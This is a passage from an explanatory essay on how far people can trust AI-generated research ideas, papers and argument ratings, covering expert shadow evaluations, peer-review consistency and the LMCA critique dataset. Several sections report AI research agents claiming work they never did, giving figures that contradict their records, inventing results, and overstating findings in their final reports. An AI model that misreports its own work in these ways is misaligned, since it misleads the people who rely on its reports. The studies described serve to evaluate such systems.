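(The total differs slightly because of rounding.) The loss of the early lead therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference. If that lead were entirely due to chance, only the final deficit would remain, and that deficit is not significant.

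The full set of proposals from the 2024 study gives some idea of how much was luck. Because the team assigned ideas at random, the ones that researchers carried out should have been typical of the whole set. Yet the AI ideas among them had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49, while the human ideas had 4.83, compared with 5.10. Suppose that these gaps came entirely from generous or harsh reviewers. New reviewers reading the same proposals would then have scored the AI ideas 0.52 lower and the human ideas 0.27 higher, which makes 0.79 of the 1.83 points. The same calculation for each measure gives:

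| Score | Difference between the changes | Amount luck could explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.63 | 34% |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.79 | 43% |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.65 | 48% |

These shares are probably too high, because some of the AI ideas that researchers carried out may really have been better than average. In the 2024 study, one researcher also picked a second list of AI ideas by hand. That list scored somewhat higher, so the shares would shrink if any of the 24 came from it.

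Regression to the mean therefore seems to explain part of the result. It explains very little of the fall in novelty, because the AI ideas' early lead was about as large in the full set as in the sample. It weakens the effectiveness result much more. The remaining 1.04 points would be a sizeable difference, but with 43 ideas it might not be statistically significant.

The way the AI system chose its proposals also inflated their scores, and comparing the sample with the full set can't correct for this. From about 200 distinct candidates per topic, the system picked those that a language model rated most promising. This favours proposals that look better than they are, and all 49 would share this advantage. The effect is part of the finding for anyone deciding how far to trust such proposals, because a person who asks a chatbot for ten plans and keeps the most impressive one is selecting in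 the same way.

### Whether newer systems do better

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. None of the 2026 work below repeats the Stanford comparison by having human researchers carry out newer models' ideas, but some of it is relevant to whether the gap has closed.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were given the titles and abstracts of earlier work that had probably led to each paper and asked to propose an idea of their own. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas, depending on the model, set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Individual proposals could still be good, and an automatic rating of how precisely each one identified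 the problem to be solved put Claude Sonnet 4.6 level with the human papers. But a reader who sees one proposal at a time wouldn't notice how often the models propose this kind of connection.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found that proposals from six models rated 11 points lower overall than human papers, and that the gap in quality was mainly in execution. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated papers trailed human ones by 2.23 standard deviations on the quality of the idea and by 0.90 on execution. The two disagree about whether ideas or execution are the greater weakness, perhaps because they cover different fields and compare different things. Both compare AI output with finished human papers, whose authors could revise or drop ideas that failed, an advantage that the human proposals in the Stanford study did not have.

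Machines can now carry out some research ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a program that turns a model's ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the program could run over 90% of the ideas that two Claude 4.5 models proposed for pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. The ideas were therefore specific enough to try, though they did not necessarily work. The researchers also used the results to improve later ideas. Evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful ideas, usually stopped making progress early. Training the model on the results raised the average quality of its ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas.

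Even with newer models, reading a research idea is evidently not a reliable substitute for trying it. In a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, Li and Chen compared the version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and access to other literature didn't prevent this.

### What a trial costs and which texts allow one

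Carrying out and scoring one idea in the Stanford study cost about $2,850, not counting computing, at rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each review. Having two to four experts read the proposal had cost $50 to $100. The trial also took up to three months, which is too long for someone who has to choose a plan this week.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that 12 leading language models were poor at screening research proposals. With an ordinary prompt, they passed on average 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. A much stricter prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then passed only 36.1% of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, about 64% of those that passed the strict prompt would be sound.

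A quicker trial starts with the step most likely to fail. Someone with one of the AI proposals could have opened the datasets on the first morning, then tried the method and the simplest alternative on twenty examples. Such a small trial can miss a modest benefit, but it would reveal a missing dataset before anyone had put a hundred hours into the project.

Even after a full trial, a non-expert can't always interpret the result. The Stanford team needed specialists to do the work and to judge it. A trial helps an outsider most when the result is obvious in Nguyen's sense, as with a repaired car. An outsider who tries a single plan also can't average out bad luck and clumsy work, as the researchers could with 43. If a diet fails, the plan may have been bad or the person may not have followed it.

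An outline can be tested differently, by writing the text it describes. Anyone writing out the printing-press outline would have to say in the third section which towns the comparison covers, and in the fourth how a pattern among towns explains Luther's break with Rome. If the fourth section was hard to write, that would suggest the conclusion claims too much. But a skilled writer may fill the gap without noticing and then credit the outline, so it helps to record every departure from it, as the Stanford participants did. Having a chatbot write the draft would reveal less, because fluent prose can hide a missing step. A successful draft shows that the outline can support an essay, but not that printing caused the Reformation, which can't be tested by experiment.

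A thesis in ethics is even harder to test. Suppose a chatbot argues that people owe as much to strangers abroad as to their own neighbours. Someone could live by this for a year, give away much of their income, and record how many people it helped and how much their neighbours lost. The results could correct a factual premise, such as how much good a donation does. But judging whether the year went well requires deciding how much the strangers' gains should weigh against the neighbours' losses, which is the question in dispute.

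## Researchers grading an AI agent's answer to their own question

When a trial is too slow or impossible, a reader can look for someone who has already worked on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of an unpublished research paper to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, browse the web and work for days without help. The agent wrote its own paper, and the researchers who had written the unpublished one graded it as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

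The test has no ground truth, so it relies on the judgment of people who have spent months on the question and know which approaches tend to fail. Because their paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't have found their answer online or learned it in training.

### Two questions and six days

The original authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, by a group that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models. Training a model on cheerful text shifts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a particular direction. The agent had to find out whether several such directions could be used to describe and control a persona.

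The second paper, by a group including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, dealt with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as clinical or financial records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new records differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not in response to harmless changes, without knowing the right answers for the new records. The method also had to depend on something specific to this type of model.

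For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for running experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors, but their papers did badly.

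| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### What months on the question let the authors see

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than general methods, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Anyone who reconstructed the argument could have noticed that it generalized from a few signals to all of them. But Viet Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, and so could accept the individual results while rejecting the conclusion.

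Other objections depended more on knowing the field. The agent presented an alternative alarm as its own contribution but described it in two incompatible ways. Under one description, the alarm was identical to an earlier team's method, and under the other it was a fraction of another team's. The agent had also written its own version of a rival method, although the original code was public. Viet Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original because a poor copy would be easy to beat. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes.

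David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected most to the choice of data and measurements. The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without giving a principle for the choice. It measured success mainly by the share of words in the model's output that came from a list of words typical of each trait. Since the agent had trained the model on text showing that trait, a high score might show only that the model had learned the vocabulary.

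The agent had also tried and failed to produce certain harmful behaviours in the model. A reviewer from another field might have taken this for a real negative finding. Africa knew that these behaviours are hard to produce at all, and thought the agent had failed largely because its training texts were small and home-made.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask ordinary reviewers to grade the same papers, so it's uncertain how much the months of work added. But AI reviewers read the papers and found many of the same faults.

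### Finding a fault and repairing it

Each agent could send its drafts to a language-model reviewer that was given only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools, and one of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviews were much harsher.

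The last internal AI review of the personas paper called the traits "hand-picked" and the most favorable possible case for the method. The last review of the TabPFN paper pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that internal signals have no advantage, which was also Viet Nguyen's main objection. But the AI reviews listed such faults among many minor ones, and mostly settled on "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

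The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A caveat can fix an overstatement. For example, the TabPFN agent's experiments could support the claim that "these six signals did not help". But the agent was supposed to design an alarm, and a caveat doesn't supply one. Viet Nguyen's review requested tests on more real data but added that they wouldn't raise the score unless the agent also came up with a new detection method, so an agent could have run all the tests and still had its paper rejected.

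To repair the persona experiments, the agent would have had to choose traits on some principle, perhaps from an established personality scale as Africa suggested, then collect new training texts and start again. It had the time and credits to do so, since it settled on an approach after five of its 42 planned hours of exploration and spent little more than a third of its model credits. The TabPFN agent gave up six approaches within fourteen hours and left more than half of its credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become locked into their first conclusions.

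A chatbot can make the same inadequate repair to an outline. If a critic objects that towns with printing presses may have turned Protestant for other reasons, the chatbot can add "although other factors may have contributed". This makes the outline more accurate, but it still contains no evidence that separates the effect of printing from that of other factors.

The reviewer's constant rejections are also weak evidence that it can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. AI reviewers can also miss flaws when they read only the text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which AI agents produced 936 studies and some of the agents set up a journal. Running the code and data for that journal exposed flaws that such reviewers had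 missed.

### Two papers and graders with an interest

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers, and they might have preferred their own method. Africa and Viet Nguyen both co-authored the study. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have affected how they designed the test and read the logs.

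Africa's review contains a trace of the second problem. In a side comment marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. The comparison may have lowered the score a little, but the objections to the traits and the word lists don't depend on it.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents' papers were unambiguously poor. Both ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them before review. The team also published the authors' reviews and invites other experts to judge the agents' work. For now, outsiders can do this properly only for the personas paper, because the team is withholding the other agent's paper and detailed logs until the original TabPFN paper is public.

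Six days is also much less than the original authors had. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since neither agent used up its credits and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. This is plausible, but a fairer test would have the original authors also grade a paper by a researcher given six days on the same question, without knowing who wrote which. Comparing the scores would show how much of the failure was due to the deadline and how much to the agent. The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative result.

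To check whether Opus 4.8 or the software around it was at fault, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better in one respect, finding a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and again its experiments were too small and its paper contributed nothing new. The repeat is evidence that the problem was not limited to one model or one piece of software. It does little to address the graders' possible bias, because Kirgis and colleagues report no score for it from Viet Nguyen and give only their own description of its faults.

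Cong Lu, one of the creators of an automated research system called the AI Scientist, isn't convinced that the researchers gave the agents the right software. In a Nature news report, translated in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Lu argues that tighter constraints on what the agent does at each stage would easily have solved some of the problems. A program could enforce a page limit or a minimum period of exploration, but it is less clear how it would make an agent think of a better experiment.

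### Newer agents and larger tests

Nature reported that the team was still testing better models and collecting more papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan runs with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates it as its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

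*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one will perform. It cites a test of 70 scientific tasks, such as analysing data and running simulations, although the newest scores come from the developers. The warning is fair, but these tasks seem closer to the engineering that Opus 4.8 had already managed than to choosing a good experiment.

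Evidence on that second skill is still discouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from another test. In the project with 936 AI-written studies, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. People had chosen only the broad themes, so these agents had to find their own questions, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations.

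*Into the Unknown* (2026) comes closest to a large shadow evaluation. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave figures that contradicted its records. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

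The scientists wrote the pass-or-fail criteria, but GPT-6 Astra did the grading. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), it judged each paper four times, and a single failed criterion was enough to fail a stage. "None" could therefore include some near misses. A written list makes it possible to grade 135 papers, which would take the scientists far too long. But it covers only the faults its writers foresaw, and few would think to include "rewrote a rival's method when the code was public".

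### Two committees judging the same papers

Kirgis and colleagues turned to the original authors partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. In peer review, specialists advise on whether to publish a paper, usually without knowing who wrote it. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested their process by sending some submissions to two separate committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
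| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |

The later figures come from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Disagreement on a quarter of papers may sound tolerable, but the committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. In 2021 they accepted 22.7%. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on

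2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

or 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. This is the same correction as Cohen's kappa, which comes to roughly 0.34.

Acceptances were much less stable than rejections. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers and rejected 77.3%. If their disagreements split evenly, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (11.5% of all papers), but accepted only 15% of the papers the other rejected. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) likewise concludes that a different committee in 2014 would have chosen only half of the same papers.

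Acceptance is still some evidence of a paper's quality. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 22.7% for a paper picked at random. But acceptance is not proof of quality, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### AI-written papers that passed

Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology, another company, reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme. People had helped to prepare that manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

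Such a success is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers failed. Suppose that a developer submits ten weak papers, each with a 15% chance of acceptance, the rate at which the second NeurIPS committee accepted papers that the first had rejected. The chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80

or 80%. Many of the rejected papers at NeurIPS were probably close to the threshold, so 15% may be too generous for really poor work. But even at 5% each, the chance is 40%. If the developer announces only the acceptance, readers can't tell this result from that of a system that submitted one good paper. Sakana AI gave the number of its submissions, so readers at least know that two of the three fell short.

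A reviewer may also be unable to see how the system got its results. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined AI Scientist-v2 and a similar tool, Agent Laboratory, and found that such tools can violate research integrity norms without anyone noticing.

### What one expert's verdict is worth

A NeurIPS committee combines the views of several reviewers, so a single reviewer should be less consistent still. In 2014, the two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55. Suppose each average came from three reviewers, and each reviewer's score was partly a view that all of them shared and partly personal. If *r* is the correlation between two single reviewers, the correlation between averages of three is

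3*r* / (1 + 2*r*) = 0.55

which gives *r* = 0.29. One reviewer's score would then be a poor guide to what the next would say.

Authors who grade an answer to their own question know the subject better than these reviewers, whom the conference matched to papers by computer, and they take more time. Their scores may well be more consistent, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't have separate experts grade the same paper independently, which would have tested this. Ordinary variation between graders probably wouldn't turn a low score into an acceptance, since even a borderline acceptance required a 4. A score of 3 or 4 from a single author would be much less certain.

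Having a paper's other authors grade the answer too would average out individual differences, but not a shared preference for the method they developed together. The economist who measured the effect of early presses would quickly see that the printing-press outline never explains why some towns had a press and others didn't, but might pay less attention to the omission of local lords. A historian who has studied the lords would give a better second opinion than the economist's co-author.

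## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments, and tests of consistency

Reviewers who grade whole research papers often disagree, perhaps partly because they have to weigh many strengths and faults against each other. Experts might agree more easily on something smaller, such as whether a single objection succeeds. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques (texts that argue against a stated position) that specialists rated by hand. The positions come from philosophy, politics, AI risk and decision theory, the study of rational choice. The team now calls the collection LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) and uses it to test how well language models can tell good arguments from bad ones.

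These subjects are full of conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. A conceptual question has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because researchers agree on how to find out. In the printing-press outline, comparing towns is empirical work, but deciding what counts as "the cause" of the Reformation is at least partly conceptual.

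### Agreeing about an argument but not about its conclusion

Cooper and colleagues assume that people can agree more easily on how good an argument is than on whether its conclusion is true. Their example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Suppose Alice defends it, and Bob objects that killing one person to save five can seem wrong even if the outcome is better, and that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite.

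People who disagree about utilitarianism could still agree that the objection about killing challenges a more central part of the theory, and that the objection about infinity is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's moral intuitions. They could also agree that the objection about infinity hardly matters if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to judge when the rater can see exactly what the other side has said.

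They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. This is fair evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve an answer, but weaker evidence that they agree on how strong each one is. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism may both teach the objection about killing but disagree about how much it weakens the theory.

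A direct test would be to recruit raters who hold opposite views, have them rate both the conclusions and the critiques, and compare how closely they agree on each. Cooper and colleagues didn't do this. They report only one case in which raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

### The seven scores

The raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

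- **Centrality**: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength**: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness**: how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity**: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning. A dense but rigorous proof can score 1.
- **Dead weight**: how much of it does no work, such as a remark that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" when the critic names none.
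- **Single issue**: whether it keeps to one objection.
- **Overall**: how good the critique is, all things considered.

To set the overall score, raters start with centrality multiplied by strength, then adjust for things such as insight, errors and padding. The rubric, or written scoring guide, contains an example that shows what the product means. Suppose someone argues that X has a 50% chance of being true, that Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either would be enough to make Z true. The chance of Z is then 75%. If X were false, it would fall to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of

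(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3

If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. The product is then 1/6, so a reader's confidence in Z should fall by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%. A direct calculation gives the same answer. X now has a 25% chance of being true and Y still has a 50% chance, so the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.625.

Averaging the centrality and strength scores would be misleading. A critique that completely refutes an irrelevant detail has a centrality of 0 and a strength of 1. The average would be 0.5 even though the critique does the position no harm, whereas the product is 0.

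Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a disagreement that doesn't matter. One position in LMCA praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, for letting them vote honestly without having to think strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third. If she is sure that the third will lose, she does best to vote only for her favourite, so she does have to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave it 0.35 overall. Finnveden may have thought that the critique attacked a smaller claim but refuted it more completely.

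Some of the rules are strict. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets no credit for strength as a critique of dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. The raters are judging the reasons themselves, whereas Goldman counted agreement among experts as evidence for a novice. "This policy could have other downsides" also gets no credit if the critic names none, because anyone who proposed the policy would already know that. A vague remark that other factors may have contributed to the Reformation would score little higher.

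A critique with one good argument and nine bad ones still gets the full product for the good one, but it loses marks for correctness. This scoring suits a test of whether a critique contains any good argument.

The separate scores can help non-experts see which part of the judgment they can't make themselves. They can tell that an objection to the third point of the printing-press outline is central, because without that point the outline has no evidence that printing made a difference. To judge how strong the objection about trading towns is, they would need to know facts about the towns.

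### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Some critiques fail for reasons that no search would reveal. One position in LMCA concerns the is/ought gap, the thesis that purely factual statements never entail a moral one. The position is that the following argument, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, bridges the gap:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
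3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look factual. LMCA includes two critiques that begin almost identically, by granting that the argument is valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". They differ on which premise already contains an "ought", which is premise 1 according to the weak critique and premise 2 according to the strong one. Three people rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4, a leading model when the paper came out, rated the weak one.

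| Score | Weak critique: three raters | Strong critique: three raters | Weak critique: Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.9 |

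The weak critique fails because premise 1 only reports what someone believes. The word "ought" is part of the description of that belief, so accepting the premise doesn't commit anyone to a moral claim. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral duties can accept premise 1 without contradiction, just as someone who knows that the moon is rock can accept that a child believes it is cheese.

Someone who denies all moral duties would, however, have to reject premise 2, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Once we know she believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, accepting the premise means accepting that he ought to. The argument reaches a moral conclusion only because premise 2 covers her moral beliefs too, which is the strong critique's point.

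Opus 4 correctly wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes, and praised the critique for making this point. A user who had asked Opus 4 to check the critique would have received a justification under seven headings, with the mistake in one sentence. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

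Experts could reasonably dispute the perfect marks for the strong critique. A philosopher might hold that "everything she believes is true" is a factual claim about a person, whatever her beliefs are about, and so rate the critique lower. That philosopher should still reject the weak critique. This pair is therefore better evidence that experts agree on what is wrong with a bad argument than that they agree on how good the best one is.

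### Scoring a model's ranking

Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ratings with a person's. If the measure is the average distance between the two, a model with no understanding could do well by rating everything about 0.3, because the average critique in LMCA scores only a little over 0.3. By mean squared error, one such measure, only a few of the best models in 2025 beat a rule that gave every critique the average score.

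They therefore also use the weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends on whether the model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair, the error is 0 if the model and the expert prefer the same critique, half the gap between the expert's two scores if the model rates the critiques equally, and the full gap if the model prefers the one the expert scored lower. The team averages the errors over all pairs for a position, then over all positions.

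Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 overall, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The error is then:

| Pair | Gap between the expert's scores | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Tied | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.53** | | **0.33** |

Random guessing would get each pair wrong half the time, for an average error of 0.27, so this model did worse than guessing. Its biggest mistake was ranking the best critique below a poor one. If its only mistake had been ranking the two poor critiques in the wrong order, its average error would have been 0.07.

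The measure can also be 0 when one of the ratings is bad. If Opus 4 had given the strong critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.95, the error for that pair would have been 0, even though it gave 0.9 to the other critique, which people thought worthless. A user who showed a chatbot only the worthless critique would see the 0.9 and have no other rating to compare it with.

In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The margins of error, around 0.017, are too wide to separate these three. GPT-4o scored 0.146, and random ratings scored 0.173. Guessing produces an average error of half the gap, so the gaps must have averaged about 0.346. GPT-5's error was 23% of that, compared with 50% for guessing and 0% for a perfect ranking.

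Extra reasoning hardly helped. Many models can produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and Cooper and colleagues compared several with this feature on and off. With it on, Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed at 0.111. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so models with the feature off still reasoned in their visible answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well models can judge critiques without any reasoning.

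A later experiment suggests that some reasoning does help. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it gave only a number. The test was small, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with those from 2025, but an error of 0.050 would be well below GPT-5's.

### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues used a second measure to compare people with each other. It is a weighted average of the differences between two sets of scores, so identical ratings give 0. The overall score counts for half, and the product of centrality and strength counts for a fifth. Emery Cooper had rated nearly everything, so they used this measure to calculate how far three other raters and GPT-5 were from her first ratings.

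| Rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three people's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but not by a huge margin. Part of GPT-5's distance could come from scoring consistently too high or too low, which this measure penalises and the ranking error mostly doesn't.

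The team also ran a more thorough exercise with 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated every critique and two others rated some, without seeing each other's scores. They then spent seven to eight hours over two meetings discussing their differences. They were supposed to change a score only because of a point about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

The raters' average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. This comparison slightly favours the human raters, because their own scores went into the group average and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion. The raters' scores were also less independent after the discussion than before it, since one persuasive person can sway several others' scores.

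Cooper's ratings improved without any discussion. They were 0.123 from the final average at first, and 0.077 after she rechecked most of them by herself. She could see ratings from the best judge models while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than checking her own work. Anyone who judges an AI-written argument can also recheck their judgment, by writing down a verdict and returning to the text later.

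Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Discussion usually brought the raters within 0.3 of each other. Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to read the text, and the other two show the limits of the premise.

One of these concerned the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only one of them free to walk. Cooper rated it 0.35 overall, and the three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only if the reader shares this intuition, and someone who thinks that only interference reduces freedom probably won't. This makes it hard to separate a rater's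 score for the argument from their view of its conclusion.

The other position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The four overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the position already took this objection into account, since anyone who proposes moving people by force presumably knows that it overrides their choices.

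Background knowledge caused a similar problem in another example. One position compares choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, which choosing the embryo does not do because the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers know of serious problems with it. A rater who takes those problems into account will score the critique lower than one who judges it as it stands, and a non-expert could rely only on a first impression.

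### Whose judgment the scores record

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people supplied 512 more ratings. With 1,458 ratings in total, at least 444 critiques must have had only one rater, so their "expert rating" is one person's opinion, usually Cooper's. If nobody else had rated the critique about legs, its score would have been 0.35, and a model that gave it 0.70 would have lost marks even though three of the four experts agreed with the model.

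The raters also have a lot in common. Four of the six wrote the paper, and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. They share interests in decision theory and AI risk, and by 2026 the four authors were working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If they share a blind spot, they will make the same mistakes and their ratings will still agree, as with the historians who shared a textbook. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have given different results.

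The rubric also treats a good critique as one that lowers the probability of a claim by some fraction. This suits analytic philosophy, in which writers break an argument into separate premises. It may suit history less well, because a useful objection to an account of the Reformation might offer a different way of seeing the period without refuting any one sentence.

Style could also distort the results. Raters couldn't see where a critique came from, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a language model had written one. A rater who recognised AI prose might mark it down, as some of the creative writers may have done in the fiction experiment. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by learning that text in the team's style tends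 to be good.

An untrained model may make the opposite mistake and overrate poor critiques, especially those written by models. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that the human expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent writing may have raised its scores. But the LMCA team had picked some of the model-written critiques because judge models overrated them, which would also produce a gap like this.

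### A larger collection

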